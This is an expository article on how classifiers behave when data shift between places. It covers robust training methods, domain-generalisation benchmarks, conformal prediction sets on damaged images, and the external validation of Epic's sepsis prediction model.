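Robust training lowers accuracy by 4 points on the common group and raises it by 45 points on the rare one. On the original mixture, average accuracy falls by 1.6 points, so a developer who tests only on that mixture may reject the robust model. If the groups become equally common in use, the robust model's average accuracy is 20.5 points higher. It has the higher average whenever the rare group makes up more than 4/49 of the cases, or about 8%.

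Average accuracy is also the wrong measure if mistakes on the rare group are especially harmful or its members are entitled to equal service. Worst-group accuracy rises from 40% to 85% regardless of the mix of groups.

### Hospitals outside the set

Group DRO prepares a classifier for mixtures of known groups, which do not include a hospital that nobody has sampled. When Koh and colleagues applied it to the three training hospitals, accuracy at the fifth hospital did not improve. They also tested invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and CORAL, which makes the network's internal features have similar averages and correlations in every place.

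| Training method | Camelyon17, new hospital: accuracy | iWildCam, new sites: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.3% | 31.0 |
| CORAL | 59.5% | 32.8 |
| IRM | 64.2% | 15.1 |
| Group DRO | 68.4% | 23.9 |

Group DRO did much better on a third data set, where the task was to detect abusive online comments and the groups in the test also appeared in training. The lowest accuracy for any demographic group rose from 56.0% to 70.0%. So the method can work when its assumption holds, though 70.0% was still far below the 92.2% average.

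IRM rests on a different assumption, that some relation between image and answer stays the same everywhere. It looks for features $\Phi$ such that one classifier $w$ is the best use of them in every training environment $e$:

$$w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w' \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every } e,$$

where $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. Suppose impala nearly always stand on dry grass at one camera site but only half the time at another. The best weight for dry grass differs between the sites, so IRM should discard the grass and keep the shape of the animal. With only three hospitals, however, a feature can look stable by accident. Koh and colleagues suspect that the poor result on iWildCam also has a technical cause, since the usual estimate of the IRM penalty may be biased when a site has few photographs.

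If developers know what will change, they can vary it during training. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of each image, for example with other colours or random crops. Like Taguchi's deliberate variation of noise factors, this makes the result depend less on whatever is varied. Koh and colleagues report that earlier researchers closed the gap between hospitals on a variant of the Camelyon17 data by varying the stain colours. Varying colours would not help if the new hospital's patients had different kinds of cancer.

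Robotics researchers extend the idea to training in simulation, where it is called domain randomisation. They vary the simulated lighting, textures and camera position so widely that the real world may look like one more variation. As with augmentation, the variation has to include the properties that differ between simulation and reality.

### DomainBed and the replies

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for training image classifiers to work in unseen places, often using different networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test for comparing these methods fairly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine algorithms on seven image collections, each time holding out one domain from training, such as sketches or a particular camera site. They gave every algorithm the same number of random trials to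 find good settings and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden domains. CORAL, the best of the other methods, averaged 67.2%, while IRM and group DRO averaged 66.0% and 65.5%. Ordinary training also beat the best previously published averages on four of the collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that their larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning explain the higher averages, and they acknowledge that some of the other methods might improve with similar care.

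The results depended on how the researchers chose the settings. Colored MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits whose colour is linked to the label in a way that changes between domains. When the researchers chose settings using held-out images from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used the hidden domain itself, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM could produce a better classifier, but a developer without data from the new domain had no reliable way to identify it.

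Koh and colleagues disagree with DomainBed about which validation data to use when choosing a model. In DomainBed, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy with validation on familiar domains and 63.8% with leaving one domain out. Almost four fifths of that difference comes from Colored MNIST. In *WILDS*, validation on a separate unfamiliar place did as well or better. On Camelyon17, it gave 70.3% accuracy at the fifth hospital, compared with 65.8% for validation on the training hospitals. Both findings may be right for their own data, because *WILDS* often has many more domains, and they resemble one another more than photographs resemble cartoons.

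*Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports a failure to reproduce DomainBed's published results from the released code and random seeds, because the code generated different trial settings. This weakens confidence in small differences between methods but doesn't show that any rival was clearly better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves question some of their data sets, since someone who needed to classify cartoons would normally collect a few labelled cartoons.

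Researchers continue to claim improvements from new algorithms. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) treats the hospital as a separate part of the model and reports the highest accuracy on unseen Camelyon17 hospitals among the methods it tests. All the methods use the same small network, so the comparison isolates the effect of the algorithm, but it doesn't show how much the algorithm would help the much larger models that pathology researchers now use.

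### What large pretrained models have changed

Developers can now start from a model already trained on an enormous collection of images. *PRISM* (2026) uses Camelyon17 and other collections of tissue images to compare eight such models, including pathology models pretrained on up to 3.1 million slides. One of its measures is AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random tumour patch above a random healthy one. CLIP, a general model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and PLIP, a pathology model of the same type, have the two lowest AUROCs on both Camelyon17 and a second data set with the same task.

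AUROC measures only how well a model ranks the patches, so it can't be compared with the 70.3% accuracy from *WILDS*. Suppose a new stain raises the score of every healthy patch from 0.2 to 0.55 and of every tumour patch from 0.7 to 0.9. The AUROC is still 1, but a program that reports a tumour whenever the score is above 0.5 would now raise a false alarm on every healthy patch. *PRISM* also finds that the eight models rank in a similar order on the two tumour data sets by AUROC, but not by calibration error. A model whose probabilities were trustworthy on one data set may therefore not be the best choice for another.

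Pretraining on millions of slides may help partly because it exposes a model to many kinds of staining, so fewer new hospitals fall outside the range of its training data. Differences between laboratories still affect these models, though. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) both give pathology models further training to reduce this effect. In the second paper, some models gained several points, but UNI2-h, one of the strongest, gained almost nothing.

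Camera traps have been harder for general models. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes CLIP's accuracy on the *WILDS* data as notably low without further training. Its method uses a few unlabelled images from the new site. On iWildCam, it beats an earlier method of the same kind by 2.1 points of macro F1 with a larger network and 5.1 with a smaller one. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) also finds large gains from fine-tuning (training the model further on the task), and reports that its method has the best macro F1 at unseen sites among those it compares.

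Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate in new places. In *WildIng* (2026), unmodified CLIP correctly identifies 39.1% of animals in one set of camera-trap photographs from a new region, but only 27.5% after researchers train a small added component on wildlife pictures from elsewhere. Some developers therefore limit how much fine-tuning can change a model. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) limits changes in the function the model computes, rather than in its parameters, and tests the method on four versions of CLIP using iWildCam.

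### How large to make the set

Pretraining doesn't tell a developer how much further change to prepare for. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derive a bound that shows what a larger Wasserstein ball gains and what it costs. Let $D$ be the distance between the training distribution and the one the model will meet. For ordinary training, the bound on the extra loss in the new place contains a term $L D$, where $L$ measures how fast the loss can change. For DRO with radius $r$, the corresponding part is

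$$L \cdot (\text{distance from the ball to the new distribution}) + C(r),$$

and the penalty $C(r)$ grows with the radius.

In a simple case, the remaining distance is $D - r$ until the ball reaches the new distribution, and zero after that. Suppose $L$ is 1, $D$ is 0.5 and the penalty is $0.4r$. Ordinary training, where $r = 0$, gives a value of 0.5. A radius of 0.5 lowers it to 0.2, but a radius of 1 raises it to 0.4 because the extra radius adds to the penalty and protects only against changes that never happen. These values are upper limits on the error, so they are more useful for explaining the compromise than for predicting a particular result.

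The best radius depends on $D$, which the developer usually doesn't know. Li and colleagues note that nobody can learn reliably under arbitrary, unknown shifts, so they study cases with partial information. DRO has the advantage when the developer knows the size of the change but not its direction. Robust satisficing can do better when the developer knows the direction but may badly underestimate the size. It sets an acceptable loss for familiar conditions, then minimises how quickly the loss can rise above that level as conditions move away from them.

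More data from the old place does not make a classifier reliable in a new one. *Welfare at Risk* (2025) simulates a policy whose effects must carry over to a different population. When the radius, meaning the size of the shift the method allows for, was zero, the guaranteed bound on the result almost never held, whether the sample had 40 people or 600. The paper recommends a radius about as large as the expected shift, plus a margin that depends on the sample size.

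The trade-off can be modest when the radius suits the problem. In a logistics-planning example, *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) finds no benefit below a radius of 0.2 and sharply diminishing returns above 0.5. Between 0.3 and 0.5, robustness improves by 18 percentage points and cost rises by 2–7%. Those values apply to one model with its own unit of distance, so a hospital could not copy them.

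Two other methods choose the radius from data. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets it near a high quantile of past forecast errors and adds a penalty to stop it from growing needlessly. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) chooses it based on how often the computed worst-case loss is at least as high as the actual average loss in test batches. This is a better criterion for a guarantee than the lowest validation loss, which would favour a small radius whenever the validation data resemble the training data.

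Both methods still need test cases that differ from the training data about as much as future cases will. In Camelyon17, ordinary training gave 84.9% accuracy at the fourth hospital, which the researchers had used to choose the settings, and 70.3% at the fifth. A developer could easily have sized the set by the fourth hospital and prepared for too small a change. A single labelled slide from the fifth would have revealed the mistake.

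## Prediction sets for images that get steadily worse

When developers can't make a classifier accurate in every new place, they can have it return a list of possible labels instead of one. It may return a single label for a clear picture and several for a blurred one. Conformal prediction builds these lists, called prediction sets, so that they contain the right label in a chosen share of cases, for example 90%. That share is the coverage. The method works with any classifier, even a poor one, but new images must resemble those used to set the length of the lists.

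Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested prediction sets on increasingly damaged images in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-C, for which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) damaged ImageNet photographs in 15 ways at five levels of severity. Each trial used 1,000 clean photographs to calibrate the sets and damaged versions of the other 49,000 to test them, with a coverage target of 90%. When the damage was Gaussian noise (random speckle), the standard method's coverage was 87% at the mildest level and 50% at the harshest.

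### How a classifier produces a confidence score

The last layer of an image classifier gives each label $k$ a number $z_k$. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

In the ordinary version, $T$ is 1, and three labels with the numbers 4, 2 and 1 get 84%, 11% and 4%. A label with 84% may not be right 84% of the time. Developers often correct this mismatch by temperature scaling, choosing the $T$ that fits best on some labelled images the classifier was not trained on. With $T = 2$, the same three labels get 63%, 23% and 14%. Accuracy doesn't change because the labels stay in the same order. But noisy images may need a different $T$ from the images used to choose it.

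In a deep ensemble, developers train several networks from different random starting points and average their probabilities. If three networks assign a label probabilities of 90%, 80% and 10%, the average is 60%, the same as if all three had assigned 60%, but the spread in their probabilities is a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

A full Bayesian treatment would average over every plausible setting of the network's weights, which would take far too much computation for a large network. Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that needs much less. It repeats the prediction many times, switching off random parts of one network each time, and measures how much the results vary.

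In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) tested dropout on a network that marks blood-vessel pixels in photographs of the retina. Temperature scaling left the calibration error unchanged at 0.038. Running thirty dropout passes was also less effective at identifying the pixels the network got wrong than comparing six flipped or rotated copies of the picture, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.88.

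### Confidence scores under shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared many of these methods on increasingly damaged images, including ImageNet-C. Calibration generally got worse as the damage increased, regardless of method. Temperature scaling did well on clean images but poorly under heavy damage, and deep ensembles performed best overall.

A newer benchmark suggests that the problem remains, though it uses engineering measurements instead of images. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven data sets. Each method had to give an interval that contains the true value 95% of the time. When the test data resembled the training data, the conformal methods' intervals contained the true value at least 94.6% of the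 time on every data set. When the test conditions were outside the training data, such as older concrete or faster ships, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval. No method was consistently better than the others.

When conditions change, the ranking of confidence scores can remain more reliable than their values. Lawal and colleagues found that ensembles still ranked their errors correctly but produced intervals that were too narrow. When Maganti tested the retinal network on two other collections of photographs, the network marked vessels less accurately, but the AUROC for detecting its mistakes stayed above 0.83. Conformal prediction corrects the values using labelled examples from one set of conditions.

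### Split conformal prediction with 99 images

The most common version, split conformal prediction, keeps some labelled images out of training and uses them for calibration. With 99 calibration images and an allowed error rate of 10%, it works as follows:

1. Run the trained classifier on each calibration image and calculate the score $s = 1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct label. A high score means that the classifier thought the right answer unlikely.
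2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold $q$.
3. For a new image, include every label whose own score, one minus its probability, is at most $q$.

With $n$ calibration images and an error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here $100 \times 0.9$ is 90.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The set then contains every label with a probability of at least 15%. If a photograph gets 60% for wolf, 25% for husky and less than 15% for each other label, its set is wolf and husky. A sharper photograph with 95% for wolf gets a set containing only wolf. If no label reaches 15%, the set is empty.

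The 90% guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the 99 calibration images and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this. Under exchangeability, when all 100 scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the new image's score is equally likely to take any place from 1st to 100th. The set contains the correct label if that place is 90th or lower, because at most 89 calibration scores are then smaller than the new one. The chance of this is 90 in 100, and ties can only raise it.

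This argument does not depend on the classifier's accuracy. A poor classifier gives correct labels low probabilities, so the threshold rises and the sets get larger.

### What the 90% is an average of

The guarantee averages over calibration samples as well as new images. A hospital calibrates once, and if its 99 images happen to be easy, its prediction sets will be too small until it recalibrates. Across samples of 99 images, coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

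In Long and colleagues' tests on clean photographs, the standard method averaged 90.1% coverage with 1.8 labels per set, but only 55% of the calibration samples gave at least 90% coverage. A stricter rule uses a higher position in the sorted calibration scores, so that at least 90% of calibration samples should reach that level. With 99 calibration images, it would use the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th. On ImageNet, the exact version of this rule reached 90% coverage for 90.4% of the samples and averaged 2.0 labels per set. Two simpler but more cautious formulas reached it almost every time, with averages of 2.4 and 2.7 labels.

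The guarantee also averages over different kinds of image. If common animals make up 80% of the photographs and the sets cover them 97% of the time, the sets can cover rare animals only 62% of the time and still reach 90% coverage overall.

In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) found much larger gaps with CLIP and two similar models. They calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches of the same 1,000 classes. Average coverage was about 86%, but 10–12% of the classes had less than 70% coverage and the worst had none. Raising the target to 99.9% increased coverage of CLIP's worst class to only 31%, and the average prediction set then contained 453 labels.

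A separate threshold for each class would solve this if conditions stayed the same and every class had enough labelled images. At an error rate of 10%, a class needs at least nine. With eight, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the set must include every label. Sharma and Dutta found that separate thresholds raised coverage for the worst class of ordinary photographs from about 20% to just over 50%, but barely helped with sketches.

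In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) use the classifier's own weights to estimate thresholds for classes that have no calibration images. On ImageNet, this raised coverage of the worst such class by 5.8 percentage points without making the sets longer on average, though the uncertainty ranged from 0.6 to 11 points. On the damaged images of ImageNet-C, the gain was 0.3 points.

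### Coverage and set size on damaged images

One might expect the sets to grow as the images get worse, since the classifier becomes less sure. With the score $1-p$ they often shrink. Octadion and colleagues calibrated on clean images and tested all 15 kinds of damage at levels 3 and 5. Six of them show the range:

| Damage | Coverage, level 3 | Coverage, level 5 | Labels per set, level 3 | Labels per set, level 5 | Empty sets, level 5 |
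|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 84.1% | 74.6% | 1.35 | 1.36 | 10.3% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 52.2% | 1.37 | 1.31 | 18.4% |
| Fog | 62.9% | 36.0% | 1.35 | 1.16 | 26.4% |
| Motion blur | 51.2% | 22.0% | 1.21 | 0.89 | 42.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 50.9% | 9.6% | 1.27 | 0.64 | 54.5% |
| Low contrast | 60.0% | 5.3% | 1.30 | 0.32 | 75.7% |

The threshold is set on clean images and stays fixed. As damage to the images spreads the probability over more labels, fewer labels reach the threshold, and many images end up with no label at all. These empty sets are at least a visible warning, unlike a set with one wrong label, which looks just like a confident correct answer. Under the worst Gaussian noise, coverage is 9.6% in this table but 50% in Long and colleagues' results, so the loss of coverage depends heavily on the classifier and settings.

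A different score makes the sets grow as images get worse. It adds up the probabilities of the correct label and all labels ranked above it. The set then includes labels from the most probable downwards, as long as their total stays within the threshold, so it grows when the classifier spreads its probability over many labels. Sharma and Dutta tested this score on noise, compression and motion blur. From level 1 to level 5, average coverage fell from 90.5% to 86.6% for CLIP, from 88.4% to 75.6% for OpenCLIP and from 88.5% to 70.0% for SigLIP. Under the worst noise, the average set held between 146 and 271 labels, depending on the model, and SigLIP's sets contained the correct label only 53% of the time. Coverage held up better than with $1-p$, but sets of around 200 labels have little practical use.

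### How far coverage can fall

The total variation distance measures how much two distributions differ. It is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

For a fixed threshold, "the set contains the correct label" is one such event. Its probability can't change by more than the distance between the old distribution $P$ and the new one $Q$, so

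$$\text{coverage under } Q \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha - \text{TV}(P,Q).$$

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives a short proof that also allows for the random choice of calibration images. Coverage can fall by the full distance. For example, if 30% of the probability moves from images that the sets cover to images they miss, the distance is 0.3 and coverage drops from 90% to 60%.

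The bound is rarely useful as a forecast. A program could probably tell slightly noisy photographs from clean ones almost every time, so the distance is close to 1. Yet mild noise lowered coverage by only about 3 points in the main experiment. Comparing the distributions of the scores instead of the images gives a tighter bound, because only the scores determine what goes into a set. But calculating the scores of the correct labels requires labelled images from the new conditions, and anyone who has enough of those can recalibrate instead.

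### Weighting the calibration images

Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, applied importance reweighting to the calibration scores. Each calibration image gets a weight $w_i$, its new probability divided by its old one, and the threshold is the smallest $q$ for which

$$\sum_{i:\,s_i \le q} w_i \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n w_i + w_{\text{new}}\Big).$$

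If every weight is 1, this again gives the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. The 90% coverage guarantee holds again if the shift is a pure covariate shift and the ratios are correct.

Developers usually have to estimate the ratios. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) treats the true ratios as unknown even for a standard collection of artificially damaged images. The old conditions must also include images like the new ones. Suppose the 99 calibration images have weights that add up to 99, and the new image is of a kind 12 times as common now as before. The right-hand side is then 0.9 × (99 + 12) = 99.9, which is more than the calibration images' total weight of 99, so the set includes every label.

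Lawal and colleagues found that this happens often. When conditions changed sharply, the weighted method gave infinite intervals for 85% of cases on average. Exact weights did not help, because too few of the old examples resembled the new cases. An infinite interval accurately reflects that lack of evidence and works as abstention. On the concrete data, though, the method gave finite intervals for a few cases, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

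Correia and Louizos choose the weights using unlabelled images from the new conditions. The correct label for such an image is unknown, but the classifier scores every possible label, so the correct label's score lies between the lowest and the highest. From these limits they calculate an upper bound on the loss of coverage, averaged over all possible targets, and look for weights that make this bound small. The limits can be far apart, and the bound then gives little information about the actual loss.

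*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a fix that reaches 90% coverage on ImageNet-C without using labels for the corrupted images. The prediction sets are very large, partly because the method replaces many of the calibration labels with random ones.

### Adjusting the error rate as answers arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, don't try to describe the shift at all. Their method lengthens the sets after a miss and shortens them slightly after a success. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the set for image $t$ missed the correct label and 0 if it did not. The error rate used for the next set is

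$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target and $\gamma$ the step size. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.02, each miss lowers the working error rate by 1.8 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.2. One miss cancels nine successes, so the rate settles only when one set in ten misses.

Adding up the first $N$ updates shows why this works for any sequence of images:

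$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^N e_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{N+1}}{\gamma N}.$$

The working rate can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set includes every label and can't miss, so the rate rises. Above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the rate falls. The right-hand side therefore shrinks as $N$ grows. If the working rate starts at 10%, the share of misses is within 4.6 percentage points of the target after 1,000 images and within 0.5 after 10,000.

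The method needs the correct answer soon after each prediction. A shop that forecasts tomorrow's sales learns the actual figure the next day, but a hospital may wait weeks for a biopsy result and may never learn the correct diagnosis for patients it sends home. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average. A method that listed all 1,000 labels for nine of every ten images and none for the tenth would meet a 90% coverage target.

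Sudden changes are hard for the same reason. The sets adjust only after they have started to miss the correct label. *Multi-model Online Conformal Prediction with Graph-Structured Feedback* (2025) includes an extreme test of online methods that alternates batches of clean images with batches at level 5, so a threshold that has adapted to one batch is wrong for the next.

### Sets with a budget for shift

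Developers who have neither reliable weights nor quick answers can decide in advance how much change the sets should withstand. Long and colleagues describe this shift budget with two numbers. Every score may move by up to $\eta$, and a share $\rho$ of the cases may change by any amount. If the new conditions stay within the budget, then for any threshold $q$

$$Q(s \le q + \eta) \;\ge\; P(s \le q) - \rho.$$

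To get 90% coverage in the new conditions, one aims for $90\% + \rho$ on the clean images and adds $\eta$ to the threshold. With 99 images, $\rho = 2\%$ and $\eta = 0.002$, the threshold is the 92nd smallest score plus 0.002. When $\rho = 0$, the budget is a Wasserstein ball around the score distribution that limits the largest movement rather than the average movement.

The table gives the results for the mildest level of motion blur, with 200 calibration samples of 1,000 clean images each. The stricter rule protects against an unlucky calibration sample, and the methods with a fixed margin add 0.02 to the threshold for the same purpose.

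| Method | Budget | Average coverage | Samples with at least 90% coverage | Median labels per set | Samples where sets include all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Stricter rule | η = 0.008 | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 3% |
| Fixed margin | η = 0.008 | 91.8% | 73% | 2.7 | 3.5% |
| Standard | η = 0.002, ρ = 2% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Stricter rule | η = 0.002, ρ = 2% | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
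| Fixed margin | η = 0.002, ρ = 2% | 96.7% | 98% | 10.7 | 34% |

The 90.7% is weak evidence for the standard method with a budget, because the researchers chose $\eta = 0.002$ and $\rho = 2\%$ so that this method would reach 90% at the mildest level. The results for heavier damage are a fairer test. With the same budget, the stricter rule reached its goal at levels 1 and 2 for noise, blur and fog, but did worse at higher levels. At level 5, the fixed margin still gave at least 90% coverage for about 40% of the calibration samples, but only by listing every label.

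### Why a larger budget makes the sets less useful

A threshold of 0.95 allows only labels with a probability of 5% or more, and because the probabilities of all the labels add up to 1, there can be at most 20 of these. Adding a margin of 0.03 to the threshold lowers the cut-off to 2% and allows up to 50 labels, and adding 0.05 lowers it to zero, which allows all 1,000. Even on clean photographs, a margin as small as 0.03 pushed the threshold above 1 for 6% of the calibration samples, which raised the average set from 3 labels to 63.

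Raising $\rho$ lengthens the sets more gradually, because it moves the threshold through the sorted scores one place at a time, but the threshold soon reaches the largest score. With 99 images and a 10% error rate, this happens at a $\rho$ of 9%, and a $\rho$ of 10% would require a 100th score, which doesn't exist. The worst Gaussian noise lowered coverage by 40 points in the main experiment. To account for that drop with $\eta$ at zero, $\rho$ would have to be at least 40%, and every set would contain every label.

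When the answer is a distance instead of a label, the sets grow smoothly. Long and colleagues also predicted where vehicles would be six seconds later, assuming constant speed and direction. Calibrating on vehicles driving straight gave a circle with a radius of 20 metres around the predicted position, which contained only 67% of the vehicles that turned. With a budget of 5 metres and 5%, the standard method gave a radius of 30 metres and covered 90.5%, while the stricter rule gave 37 metres and covered 96.9%. A circle that wide may include a whole junction, which gives a driver or a planning program little to act on. A better calibration method can't shrink the circle, so the forecast of the turn would have to improve.

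There is no known general way to set the right budget before conditions change, and Long and colleagues list this as an open problem. Developers can instead calibrate on images harder than those they expect. Sharma and Dutta found that CLIP's sets covered 86% of sketches when calibrated on ordinary photographs. When they calibrated on sketches, coverage was 90% on other sketches and 93% on ordinary photographs. Developers still have to guess which images will be hard enough, and this approach does not protect the worst classes.

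## A hospital sepsis alarm that met different patients

Hospitals can't be certain which patients have sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Its early signs are vague, and researchers usually work out afterwards who had it from the tests and drugs that doctors ordered. A sepsis alarm can therefore score badly in a new hospital because the patients differ, or because the people testing it define sepsis differently.

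Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records software to many US hospitals, built the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model from 405,000 patient encounters and released it in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of facts about a patient into a risk score. The software updates the score several times an hour, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert.

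### The 2021 test at Michigan

External validation means testing a model on patients from outside the place where it was developed. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's model. They used 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). About 7% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis.

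The model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranked septic patients above the others, was 0.63, while Epic's documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* also reports that, at the hospital's alert threshold score of 6, sensitivity (the share of septic patients who triggered an alert) was 33% and specificity (the share of other patients who did not) was 83%. Alerts went off for 18% of all hospitalisations, and only 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff would have needed to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The researchers also found that the model was poorly calibrated.

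Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as saying that the low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic added that the alarm would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. This seems to be the same result that the researchers had presented as a weakness, since 183 is about 7% of the 2,552 septic cases.

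A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, as Epic said, but it would also have caught a smaller share of septic patients than the 33% the researchers found. It could not have raised the AUROC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

### Why Epic's figure was higher

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the US government's and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

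Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing matters, using about 77,000 hospitalisations at Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score from a patient's stay, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.53 when they stopped at the first order for a blood culture, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). With a stricter cut-off, at the start of treatment, it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The AUROC probably fell because the model used information such as antibiotic orders, which doctors give once they already suspect sepsis, so they learn little from an alert at that point.

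The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because very sick patients often look septic even when they are not.

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the results for each hospital. At the two where about 12% of cases involved sepsis, the AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56. At the two with the least sepsis, under 5%, the AUROC was 0.72. The pattern has exceptions, such as a hospital with 8.2% sepsis and an AUROC of 0.70.

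Patel and colleagues at Northwell Health reviewed 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, according to their abstract. The sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range. That average comes from only three studies, and most of the patients were in the nine-hospital study. It excludes a study that found an AUROC of 0.83 when it used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis. Results varied so much between sites that the average is a poor guide to how the model performs at any one hospital. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models.

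### The revised model and Sepsis Watch

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using one formula, and each hospital can train it on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The table shows the results when each health system's threshold is set to catch 60% of septic patients.

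| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold score | Specificity | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The first version's AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so the new model is clearly better. But the rise from the 2021 figure of 0.63 overstates the improvement, because the newer tests include emergency visits that ended without admission. These patients rarely have sepsis and are easy to rank as low risk. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found that the second version had an AUROC of 0.89 over all visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals, but only 0.75 among patients admitted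 from the emergency department. Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who became septic within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of septic cases at Michigan.

The AUROC still depends on the definition of sepsis. With the same patients and scores, Dutta and colleagues got 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three standard definitions. The second version seems to rely less on doctors' suspicions than the first. For the definition it was trained on, its AUROC did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order, but it fell to 0.75 when they stopped at the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

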